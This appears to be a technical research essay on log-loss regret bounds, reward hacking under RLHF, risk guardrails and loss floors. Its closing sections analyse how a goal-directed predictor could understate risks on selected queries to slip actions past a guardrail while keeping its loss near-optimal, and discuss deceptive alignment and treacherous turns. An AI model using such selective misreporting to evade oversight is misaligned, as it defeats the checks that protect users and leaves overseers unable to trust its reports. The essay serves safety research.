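A bound of 4.5% of R isn't reassuring when R includes a catastrophe. Suppose acting gains 1,000 units and any severe harm that follows subtracts 1,000,000. If p is the probability of that harm, the expected value of acting is 1,000 − 1,000,000 · p, so the agent should act only if p is below 0.1%.

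Now suppose the true risk is 1% and the predictor reports 0.05%. The agent expects to gain 500 units and acts. The true expected value is −9,000, while doing nothing is worth 0, so the regret is 9,000. The divergence on this query is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0005) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9995) = 0.0205 nats

Here R is 1,000,000, so the bound R√(2·KL) is about 202,000, more than twenty times the actual regret. Most of the gap comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is loose for rare events. The total variation distance is 0.0095, so the bound 2R·TV is 19,000. Doing nothing has the same utility under every outcome, which removes one of the two error terms and lowers the bound to 9,500.

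For a known threshold, we can calculate the worst case exactly. If the threshold is 0.1% and the true risk p is higher, the agent should hold back, and it will act only if the reported risk is below 0.1%. The smallest divergence that allows this mistake is d(p‖0.1%), because reports further below the threshold add log loss without changing the action.

| Divergence on the query, in nats | Highest true risk at which the agent could still act | Regret | R√(2·KL) |
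|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.15% | 480 | 14,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.27% | 1,700 | 45,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.82% | 7,200 | 141,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 36,500 | 447,000 |

With a divergence of at most 0.01 nats, the agent would still not act when the hazard is 1%. If it overstates a risk, it loses at most the 1,000 units it would have gained by acting.

### Log loss as a sum over decisions

Log loss itself can be written in terms of threshold decisions. Take an agent for whom harm costs 1 unit and acting gains c, so that it acts when the risk is below c. If the forecast q and the true probability p are on the same side of c, the agent makes the right choice. If they are on opposite sides, its regret is |p − c|, as *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) notes. The excess log loss adds up these regrets over every possible threshold:

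d(p‖q) = ∫ |p − c| / (c(1 − c)) dc, with c running between q and p

This follows from the slope in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). At q = c, the slope is the regret at threshold c multiplied by the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), and integrating it from p to q gives the divergence. In the worked example, thresholds between 0.1% and 1% account for 0.0141 of the 0.0205 nats.

Schervish (1989) showed in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems are special cases of one method for comparing forecasters. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the integral form to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and describes it as essentially a consequence of Taylor's theorem.

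Scoring rules weight decision thresholds differently. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) contrasts the Brier score, whose weight is 2 at every threshold, with log loss, whose weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.1%, the log-loss weight is about 1,000.

These large weights still give an agent little protection against catastrophe. Suppose acting always gains 1 unit and harm loses 1/c units, which is the more natural scale when a routine action carries a small chance of disaster. Regret is then |p − c|/c, and log loss weights it by 1/(1 − c), which is close to 1 for every small threshold. Thresholds below 0.1% therefore get little total weight, because they make up only a thousandth of the range.

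Suppose the gain is still 1,000 but the loss from harm is a billion, so the agent should act only if the risk is below one in a million. If the true risk is one in 10,000 and the predicted risk is one in two million, the agent acts and the regret is 99,000. That is eleven times the regret in the earlier example, but the divergence is 0.00043 nats, about a fiftieth as large.

A developer who knows which thresholds matter can choose other weights. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses weights proportional to c^(α−1) · (1 − c)^(β−1). Lowering α relative to β moves weight toward low thresholds. The score remains strictly proper as long as every range of thresholds gets some weight. If all the weight were on a single threshold, a forecaster could report any number on the correct side of it and get the same score.

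### When losses have no upper limit

The regret bound gives no finite limit if R is infinite. Suppose a predictor gives probability δ to an outcome that has probability zero under the target, and that this outcome is worth 1/δ² units. The excess log loss is about δ nats, but the expected value rises by 1/δ. With δ = 0.001, an error of about 0.001 nats adds 1,000 units to the expected value, and a smaller error can add more.

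Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgments. This learned reward is the true utility plus an error. They found that whether the usual penalty on KL(tuned‖base) keeps the error from doing damage depends on how often the base model's outputs receive extreme rewards.

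A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Theorem 1 shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, some other distribution has a mean as high as we like and a KL divergence from the original as small as we like. The proof moves a total probability of c/t onto values above t, which adds at least about c to the mean. The divergence is at most about c/t times minus the logarithm of the original chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, minus that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t grows.

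Suppose the base model's outputs earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for t ≥ 1, and the tuned model raises that probability to 10/t.

| Reward level t | Tuned model's chance of exceeding it | Rise in average reward | KL(tuned‖base), in nats | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 15 | 0.00029 | 18.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 15 | 0.0000004 | 25.3 |

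If the chance of exceeding t were instead e^(−t), a light tail, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats in every row.

The same theorem applies to forecasts if we call the tuned model the target and the base model the predictor. If the predictor's forecast of losses has a heavy tail, the target's expected loss can exceed the predictor's expected loss by any amount while the excess log loss stays as small as we like.

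Theorem 3 extends the result to language models that earn a reward for the complete text. If the error makes the learned reward heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed, a tuned model can earn arbitrarily high reward as its divergence from the base model approaches zero, and be no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, they prove that weakening the divergence penalty raises true utility without limit.

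They then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The rewards looked light-tailed for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for 30,000 random token sequences were light-tailed. A search for high-reward texts found none that a tuned model could exploit without a large divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues could not search every text, and they point out that they proved only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them.

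Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that strong optimization improves true performance either, because real errors are probably not independent of utility. For instance, if errors are large only on mediocre outputs, strong optimization will select those outputs. Kwa and colleagues use this dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true performance fell under strong optimization.

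Later work has changed the penalty or the reward. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the tuned and base models, while order-2 Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a rare event with a very large ratio affects the Rényi divergence much more. The last column of the table rises where the KL column falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi limit keeps the reward finite for heavy tails that shrink like an exponential of a power of t, which excludes power laws like the one in the table. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward closer to the true one than KL did.

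*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) instead rewards a response by the estimated probability that people would prefer it to a reference response. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the regret bound applies again. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting a reward can itself misstate the goal. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

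### Optimizing against an imperfect score

The regret bound also assumed that the agent's choice doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, Q makes a separate prediction for each action, and the bound requires Q to be accurate for both the best action and the one the agent chose. The agent chose its action because it scored highly under Q, and that score may be high because of an error in Q.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right about every action except one that makes up 0.1% of its training data. The true reward for that action is 0 but the model predicts 1.01, while the best available action earns 1. The model's average error on the data is about 0.001. A policy that maximizes the learned reward always chooses the bad action and earns 0, so a very small average error leads to the largest possible regret.

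A reward model can even minimize its training loss exactly and still lead to a poor policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a small problem in which the feedback mixes up what is good in itself with what leads to something good, so the learned reward matches each state's long-run value, up to a constant. If the largest reward is high enough, the policy that maximizes the learned reward earns an average true reward of −1, while the best policy's average is positive.

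*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists how estimation error grows under optimization among the field's most important open problems. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) measured the effect with language models that optimized designs for a low-compute simulator's score. A control experiment scored the same selected designs with two reference simulators. As optimization pressure increased, regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 under the reference that rated the low-compute simulator's best design poorly, but fell from 0.313 to 0.199 under the reference that agreed on the best design. The extra regret therefore came from the mismatch between simulators, not from optimization itself.

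A reward model that errs on the low side is harder to exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. Policies trained on a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic about unfamiliar responses did not need the penalty.

### Safety margins

Claim 4.18 in the 2026 Scientist AI paper generalizes the conservative margins described in the previous section. Suppose the Predictor's answer is within δ of the Bayesian posterior with probability above 1 − β. Then, with at least the same probability, an answer between ℓ + δ and h − δ implies that the posterior is between ℓ and h.

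For the threshold of 0.1%, δ must be below 0.1 percentage points, or no report could pass. If we derive δ from Pinsker's inequality, the divergence on the query must be below 0.000002 nats, but the exact range for p allows a larger divergence. The table shows the highest report that rules out a true risk above 0.1%, and the highest report a predictor could give for an action with no risk.

| Divergence on the query, in nats | Highest report that rules out a risk above 0.1% | Highest report for a harmless action |
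|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.087% | 0.001% |
| 0.0001 | 0.062% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 0.016% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0000017% | 1% |

If the predictor's error is 0.0001 nats, a guardrail that blocks every action with a predicted risk above 0.062% will stop all actions whose true risk exceeds 0.1% and still let harmless ones through. At 0.001 nats, a wide enough margin will still stop the risky actions, but the predictor could report enough risk for harmless actions that the guardrail blocks them all. A margin is therefore useful only if the error is small relative to the risk threshold.

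Even then, the margin gives no protection on the rare queries where the error bound fails. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future work could explicitly estimate the error in the risk estimate and adapt the threshold to it.

An experiment in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) illustrates why caution on average isn't enough. One of its guardrails uses the highest probability of harm that any still-plausible theory assigns. Under a strict standard of plausibility, this guardrail often overestimated harm, but it usually underestimated it for actions with a true harm probability of 50%.

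### A guardrail on log-odds

The guardrail in the Scientist AI paper compares two risks instead of checking one against a fixed probability. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by α or more.

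A limit on log-odds does not set a fixed limit on expected harm, because the rise in probability it allows depends on the starting risk. For small risks, a rise in log-odds is nearly a proportional rise in probability, so with α = 0.1 the guardrail allows a risk of one in a million to rise by about 10%. It would block an answer that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a million, although this adds less than one in a million to the risk. If the risk without the answer is 20%, the guardrail allows a rise to 21.6%. With a harm cost of 1,000,000, those 1.6 percentage points add about 16,000 units of expected harm.

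Comparing two predictions cancels errors they share. If the Predictor reports half the true risk in both cases, the difference in log-odds hardly changes. Errors in opposite directions are more serious. Suppose releasing an answer doubles the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the Predictor reports 0.14% for both. The guardrail then detects no increase, even though the divergences on the two queries are only 0.00006 and 0.00011 nats.

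### Small risks that add up

The total risk can be large even if every action passes the guardrail. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent risk just under 0.1%, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* found that risk accumulated this way in simulated episodes of repeated choices where harm kills the agent. One guardrail calculated risk from the true theory, so its estimates had no error. Deaths stayed near zero when its threshold was strict enough, but the chance of death was high when it allowed risks of up to 10% per action.

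Increases in log-odds can accumulate in the same way. If each of 1,000 releases increases the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, the total increase is 10, which raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2.2%. The guardrail may not detect this because it compares the predicted risk of releasing an answer now with that of withholding it. When the context includes the earlier releases, both predictions already reflect the risk those releases created.

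Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish α, the limit for one release, from A_safe, the limit on the rise in log-odds over the whole deployment compared with never releasing anything. They say developers must check or assume that even a guardrail using the exact posterior stays within A_safe, because this doesn't follow from the limit on each release. For a deployment of known length, they suggest dividing A_safe among the releases or keeping a running risk budget, and leave the details to future work.

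Dividing the budget evenly requires very accurate probabilities. If A_safe is 0.1 and the system will make 10,000 releases, each can raise the log-odds by at most 0.00001. For a risk of 0.1%, the divergence between the risk before and after such a rise is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats, far below any realistic limit on excess loss.

Random errors matter less than errors in one direction. If each release adds an independent, zero-mean error of about 0.001 to the log-odds, the errors over 10,000 releases add up to about 0.1. If they all understate the risk, they add up to 10. The paper's safety theorem concerns coordinated errors of this kind.

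But the guardrail's filtering can turn random errors into a consistent bias. Suppose every candidate answer would raise the log-odds by 0.02, the limit is 0.01, and the Predictor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 16% of the answers pass, all because the Predictor underestimated their risk, and each adds twice the permitted amount.

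## Estimating how low the loss could go

The calculations so far took the excess loss as given. In practice, a developer has to estimate the floor and subtract it from the measured loss, so any error in the estimate produces an error of the same size in the excess. If a model's loss is 1.920 nats per token, a floor of 1.919 leaves an excess of 0.001, while a floor of 1.820 leaves 0.1, a hundred times as much.

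### The entropy of printed English

Claude Shannon tried to measure the floor for English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), using a guessing game. A person reads a text up to some point and guesses the next character, a letter or a space, until they get it right. Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. The method relies on what speakers of a language already know about its statistics.

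If the person always guesses in order of probability, an identical twin could recover the text from the numbers of guesses alone, so the numbers have the same entropy as the text. Let qᵢ be the share of characters that took i guesses. The entropy H per character, in bits, then satisfies

Σ i · (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) · log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ · log₂ qᵢ

Suppose that 80% of characters take one guess, 10% take two and 10% take three. The limits are then 0.48 and 0.92 bits per character. The true value is 0.92 if the reader faces the same 80/10/10 odds at every character, and 0.48 if 70% of characters are certain and the other 30% are three-way ties. Both situations produce the same record of guesses, so a longer game doesn't narrow the range. Shannon's experiment gave limits of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

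Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. The subject divides their money among the 27 possible characters, and the bet on the correct one pays 27 times its stake. Someone who puts a fraction b of their money on the correct character multiplies their capital by 27b. If they start with 1 unit and have Sₙ units after n characters, the estimate is

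log₂ 27 − (1/n) · log₂ Sₙ

This is the average log loss of the subject's bets, in bits. Unlike guesses, bets reveal probabilities as well as rankings, so the estimate converges to the entropy if the subject knows the true probabilities. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that the gambling method gave an upper bound of 1.25 bits per character on the text Shannon had used. A gambler with that score multiplies their money by about 11 per character on average.

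Machines were then much worse than people at estimating entropy, and Kontoyiannis asked why in a note from the 1990s. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* simulated Shannon's game to narrow the range and concluded that the entropy was probably below 1.0 or 1.1 bits, a level that no language model had reached at the time.

The table converts these figures to nats for four characters, roughly the length of an English token.

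| Method | Bits per character | Nats per four characters |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 characters equally likely | 4.75 | 13.2 |
| Shannon, statistics of up to eight letters | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Shannon, guessing game | 0.6 to 1.3 | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| Cover and King, gambling | at most 1.25 | at most 3.5 |
| Simulated guessing game | below 1.0 to 1.1 | below 2.8 to 3.0 |

Shannon's range is almost 2 nats per token wide. It also comes from one book, without punctuation or capital letters, so it doesn't give the minimum loss for a modern training set that mixes web pages, code and many languages.

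### Why better models give only upper bounds

A predictor's expected loss is the entropy plus a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Every model's loss is therefore an upper bound on the entropy, apart from sampling error. A better model lowers this bound, but we can't tell from its loss alone how much further the loss could fall.

Shannon's lower limit doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the subject guesses in the ideal order. If someone plays the game with the digits of π, starting a million places in, and doesn't know which number they come from, every number of guesses from one to ten is equally common. Shannon's upper and lower limits are then both 3.32 bits per digit, although the entropy is zero because the digits are completely determined.

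### The constant in scaling laws

Developers usually estimate the floor for real training text by extrapolation. They train a series of models of increasing size, record the losses and fit a formula called a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who introduced the Chinchilla model in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms approach zero and the loss approaches E. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) gives the fitted values as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. For a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.92 nats per token, which is 0.23 above E.

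Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to 240 data points from the original study and got a constant of about 1.82. Subtracting this from the same loss of 1.92 leaves 0.10 nats, less than half the earlier figure. The two sets of parameters differ by far more than chance would explain. Some parameters are also very uncertain. For example, the refit estimates B as 2,085, five times the original value, with a standard error of 1,293.

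The constant is hard to determine because a change in E can be almost cancelled by changes in the other parameters. Take two simplified laws in which x is training compute relative to the smallest model:

| Compute x | 1.70 + 1.300 · x^(−0.2) | 1.80 + 1.205 · x^(−0.2276) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.005 |
| 10 | 2.520 | 2.513 |
| 100 | 2.218 | 2.222 |
| 30,000 | 1.865 | 1.915 |
| No limit | 1.700 | 1.800 |

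If the largest model in the series has x = 100, the two curves differ by at most about 0.007 nats over the measured range. Ordinary variation between training runs could hide that difference, yet their floors are 0.1 nats apart.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied this ambiguity in published scaling data. The usual fitting procedure runs a local search from many starting points and keeps the best result, which doesn't guarantee that no better fit exists. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead wrote a search that divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates a lower limit on the fitting error in each box, and discards boxes that can't beat the best fit found so far. It splits the remaining boxes and repeats these steps until the best fit is provably close to the optimum. On four published series of models, the usual procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180%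 above the minimum.

On the same four series, estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 among fits that matched the data at least as well as the usual one. Part of that spread comes from poor optimization, because the worse the usual fit is, the more alternatives match the data at least as well. But better optimization doesn't remove the spread. On synthetic data, two fits whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 74.6 when extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run.

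*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and training data holds up well. This doesn't settle the value of the constant E, because E is the same for every division of compute and so doesn't affect which one is best.

The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei list an alternative that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020, which has no constant term, so its predicted loss falls to zero as models and datasets grow. That formula must eventually fail because text certainly has some entropy, but a good fit over the measured range doesn't show at what scale.

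Even a perfectly estimated E might not equal the entropy of the text, because E is the limit of the loss for one architecture, training method and mixture of data. It includes any errors that making the network larger never corrects. It also averages over kinds of text whose minimum losses differ.

The uncertainty about the loss floor is far larger than the errors that matter for safety. Reporting a 1% risk instead of 99% on one query in a million adds 0.0000045 nats to the average loss, as an earlier section showed. The two estimates of Chinchilla's constant differ by about 27,000 times that amount. The same section showed that sampling noise in the measured loss would usually hide such an error even if we knew the floor exactly.

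### Data that look random to every efficient learner

When a loss stops falling, it may have reached its lowest possible value, or only the lowest value any practical learner can reach. Cryptography shows how far apart these two values can be. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage.

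Suppose the training data are strings of a billion bits, each produced from a random 256-bit seed. The seed determines the string, so the string's entropy is at most 256 bits, or about 177 nats. That is less than 0.0000002 nats per bit of the string. A predictor with unlimited computing power could try every seed, discard those that don't produce the beginning of the string, and then predict almost all of the rest correctly.

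No efficient predictor can do noticeably better on the generator's output than 0.693 nats per bit, the loss from giving 0 and 1 equal probability. Every predictor has an expected loss of at least 0.693 on truly random bits, so if one did noticeably better on the generator's output, someone could efficiently tell the two apart by checking whether its loss on an unknown string was clearly lower. By definition, no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

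The training curve on these data would flatten at 0.693, for larger models too. A scaling law fitted to these curves would give E = 0.693, although almost all of that loss is excess. The argument assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

Ordinary text contains little output from such generators, but it does contain other tokens that are fully determined and take a lot of computation to work out, such as the prime factors of a large number or the checksum of a file. A flat loss on these tokens looks the same as a flat loss on truly unpredictable ones. Some plateaus also end, as Wang and colleagues saw when they tracked the loss on individual tokens.

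A developer could use the best efficient predictor as the reference instead of the true distribution. This would be more realistic, but the difference between the model's loss and that predictor's loss is not in general a KL divergence, so the inequalities in earlier sections would not apply without further argument.

### Tasks with a known floor

Researchers can avoid these problems by generating data from a process they fully understand. For example, a program can choose a coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, flip the coin many times, and train a network to predict each flip from the earlier ones. After n flips with h heads, the Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The irreducible loss is 0.693 nats on the first flip, 0.637 on the second and 0.606 on the third, and it falls toward a limit of exactly 0.5 as the sequence grows.

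The ideal answer to each query can also be computed. After ten heads in a row, the posterior probability of heads is 11/12, or 91.7%. If the network gives 85%, its divergence on that query is 0.020 nats, whatever its average loss. Researchers can include a rare kind of coin, generate as many test examples of it as they like, and measure how much error is concentrated there.

For data closer to real text, researchers can generate documents with one language model and train another on them. The first model's probabilities are then the target. At each position, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate the KL divergence directly instead of estimating it from the token that came next. This removes much of the sampling noise in the measured loss.

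Such experiments can show how a particular architecture and training method distribute their errors, but they can't show the floor for real data. They also leave out the hardest cases by design. People can calculate the floor on these tasks because the ideal answers take little compute, so nothing in them behaves like the pseudorandom strings.

### An objective that is zero at the posterior

Bengio and colleagues (2026, Requirement 3.34) require a training objective J that is never negative and is zero only if the Predictor's answer equals the Bayesian posterior on every query in a fixed family. A developer who could compute J would not need to estimate a floor, since any value above zero would be excess.

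One objective that meets the requirement is J, the average squared difference between the Predictor's answer and the posterior, where each query has a positive probability π. But calculating J requires the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues describe as intractable in general. Log loss on sampled outcomes doesn't require the posterior, but its minimum is an entropy, so the floor is unknown again.

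Objectives like those of generative flow networks can avoid this problem. For any single theory, a program may be able to calculate the prior probability times the probability that the theory gives to the data. The posterior is this product divided by its sum over all theories. That sum is hard to calculate, but the network can learn it along with its answers.

Suppose that a coin lands heads three times in a row and there are three theories about it:

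| Theory | Prior | Prior × probability of the data | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: heads 50% of the time | 80% | 0.1000 | 36.6% |
| B: heads 90% of the time | 10% | 0.0729 | 26.7% |
| C: always heads | 10% | 0.1000 | 36.6% |

The network learns a probability Q for each theory and one number Z. For each theory, the loss is the squared difference between ln(Z · Q) and the logarithm of the product in the third column. All three losses are zero exactly when Z is 0.2729 and every Q equals the posterior, so we know the minimum is zero without calculating the posterior.

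The weakness is that training must visit every theory. If it never visits C, the network can set Z to 0.1729 and give A 57.8%, B 42.2% and C almost no probability, with zero loss on every theory it has visited. If an action is harmful only when C is true, its posterior risk is 37%, but the network's estimate is close to zero.

If the check covers every theory and the two logarithms differ by at most δ for each, the divergence from the posterior is at most 2δ nats. A small average difference over the visited theories does not limit the divergence in this way.

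No one can measure J on all queries either. Bengio and colleagues limit the length of queries, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens. In practice J has to be an average over sampled queries, and their Requirement 5.17 defines it that way, with a minimum share of the weight on safety-relevant queries. For the squared-error version, the Predictor's error on a query with weight π is at most √(J/π). This bound guarantees an error of at most one percentage point on a query with π = 10⁻¹² only if J is 10⁻¹⁶ or less.

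A practical Predictor can't reach zero loss, because its answers lie strictly between 0 and 1, while the posterior for a statement that the data prove or refute is exactly 1 or 0. Bengio and colleagues treat answers of exactly 0 or 1 as limits that training approaches. Their formalism also counts statements like "the posterior probability of this event is below 5%" as queries with definite answers, and working out those answers can take any amount of computation. The pseudorandom generator is an extreme case. At almost every position in a very long output, the earlier bits nearly determine the next one, so its posterior is close to 0 or 1, but no efficient Predictor can guess that bit correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time.

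If the query family includes many questions of this kind, the lowest J that a practical Predictor could reach is unknown but above zero. A developer who saw J level off couldn't tell how much of the remaining loss came from questions that no practical system could answer and how much came from avoidable errors, including errors about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave it to future work to measure the error due to limited computation.

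## Whether a goal-directed predictor could keep a near-optimal loss

A developer who doesn't know which errors make up the remaining loss can't be sure they are all accidental. In principle, a predictor could match the target on almost every query and depart from it only where a wrong answer would serve some goal. We first consider whether a developer could detect such a predictor from its loss, leaving aside how likely training is to produce one.

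### What selective deviation adds to the loss

The predictor's average excess loss is the training weight of the queries where it deviates times its mean excess loss on them. The predictor can change a decision without reversing its answer. If a guardrail blocks actions with a predicted risk above 0.1%, the predictor can get any action through by reporting 0.09%. The table shows how much that report adds to the loss on one query, and the share of training queries on which the predictor could give it while keeping its average excess loss at 0.001 nats.

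| True risk | Excess loss from reporting 0.09%, in nats | Largest share of training queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.27% |
| 99% | 6.9 | 0.015% |

Even a harm that takes thousands of errors can fit within this allowance. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm on a large scale, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all. If the Predictor answers a billion queries and the training distribution resembles use, those replies are one query in 100,000. Reporting a 0.09% risk for each would add only 0.00007 nats to the average loss, even if the true risk were 99%.

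Bengio and colleagues require safety-relevant queries to have a minimum share of the training weight, which can change the result. Suppose a million of the billion queries are about harm, and developers raise these queries' share of the weight from 0.1% to 10%. The 10,000 critical queries among them then carry 0.1% of the weight, and the same errors add 0.0069 nats, about seven times the allowance.

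### What the predictor would need

A goal-directed predictor with a near-optimal loss has to recognize the queries that matter to its goal. The Scientist AI Predictor has no memory of earlier queries, so it would have to recognize such a query from its text or the context provided with it.

The predictor can be crude at recognizing which actions serve its goal. Understating the risk of a harmless action adds almost nothing to the loss, so misjudgments raise the loss substantially only for dangerous actions that don't serve the goal. If 0.1% of training queries are about actions with a 99% risk, a predictor that reports 0.09% for all of them has an excess loss of 0.0069 nats. To get below 0.001 nats, it has to answer about six in seven of them accurately. If such queries have 10% of the weight, it can misreport only about one in 700 and stay below that threshold.

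Errors on queries that never occur in training don't add to the training loss, so a predictor that could distinguish use from training could make any errors in use without raising that loss.

The predictor's answers to related questions also have to agree. Suppose a chatbot's reply tells a user to mix two chemicals. The target gives a 99.5% chance that the user will do it, and a 99.5% chance that the mixture will then injure them. If the predictor gives the same two answers but reports a 0.09% overall risk of injury, anyone can find the contradiction without knowing the true risk, because the first two answers multiply to about 99%. To hide the contradiction, the predictor has to falsify one of those two answers as well, and then any answers that depend on it. If each false answer in the chatbot example required twenty more with the same weight and error, the total excess would rise from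 0.00007 to 0.0014 nats, which is over the allowance.

Bengio and colleagues build this check into training. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that support an answer, the Predictor assigns probabilities to them, and the objective penalizes explanations that don't support their conclusions. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that an inner optimizer, a goal-directed process within the network's weights, might produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. But they argue that such an optimizer would have to reveal its goals in the explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which they call "high-loss". The chatbot example suggests that the loss is high only if training gives the affected queries enough weight.

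A predictor could also stay consistent by giving one false theory too much probability and reasoning correctly from it. Bengio and colleagues mention a predictor that overweights the theory that a hidden malicious agent explains the data. The excess loss then depends on every training query where that theory and the target differ.

Finally, recognizing queries and keeping false answers consistent takes some of the network's capacity. Log loss has no term for complexity, but a Bayesian prior based on description length penalizes it, since every ten extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight about a thousandfold.

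In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that neural networks are "never going to be perfect" and that the system should use its confidence intervals to reject questions it can't answer reliably. This should help with unintentional errors, but a predictor that gave false answers in pursuit of a goal could also report high confidence in them.

### Deceptive alignment

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued that training could produce a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal its developers didn't choose. They used the term deceptive alignment for when such a system behaves well in training because good behavior serves its goal. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 forum post, describes a broader worry, that a system could perform well during training and then competently pursue unwanted goals after deployment. It calls this a treacherous turn whether or not the system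 intends to deceive anyone.

A near-optimal loss doesn't rule out a goal-directed predictor. A network that predicts accurately as part of a plan has the same loss as one with no plan if both make the same predictions on the training data.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people very badly, whereas training pushes it to be indistinguishable from a human. This argument is strongest for behavior that would show up in training. A takeover that happened once, after training, would be a serious failure to imitate people but would add nothing to the training loss.

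Cohen and Hutter also respond to Yudkowsky's (2008) argument that good prediction requires some part of the system to choose what to think about, and that this part might seek control over humanity to predict better. They reply that the part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest theory that fits its experience is that those choices have no other effects. To seek control, it would need a more complex theory of how its choices affect the outside world, an effect it has never observed. This reply covers a part whose goal is to make the current prediction accurate. It applies less clearly to one that acquired some other goal from the human behavior it learned to predict.

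### Goal-directed hypotheses in a universal prior

Christiano (2016) raised a different possibility, for ideal Bayesian predictors rather than neural networks. As Cohen and Hutter restate his argument, a universal prior, such as the one in Solomonoff induction, gives some weight to the explanation that intelligent inhabitants of a simulated world are broadcasting the data. The inhabitants guess that someone might be using a predictor with this prior, and choose their broadcasts at random in the hope of matching what it has observed. If they succeed, their world counts as a plausible explanation. They can then broadcast a well-timed "mistake", and the predictor will repeat it.

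The argument needs this explanation to be simple enough to compete with the true one. Cohen and Hutter say it isn't, because the inhabitants have to sample from some distribution over important, exploitable worlds, and a program that samples directly from that distribution, without inhabitants, should be shorter. They also reject the suggestion that the inhabitants save bits by not having to specify where in the world the data come from, because the inhabitants need just as much luck to choose the right place. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers his argument possibly, but not likely, correct for real systems.

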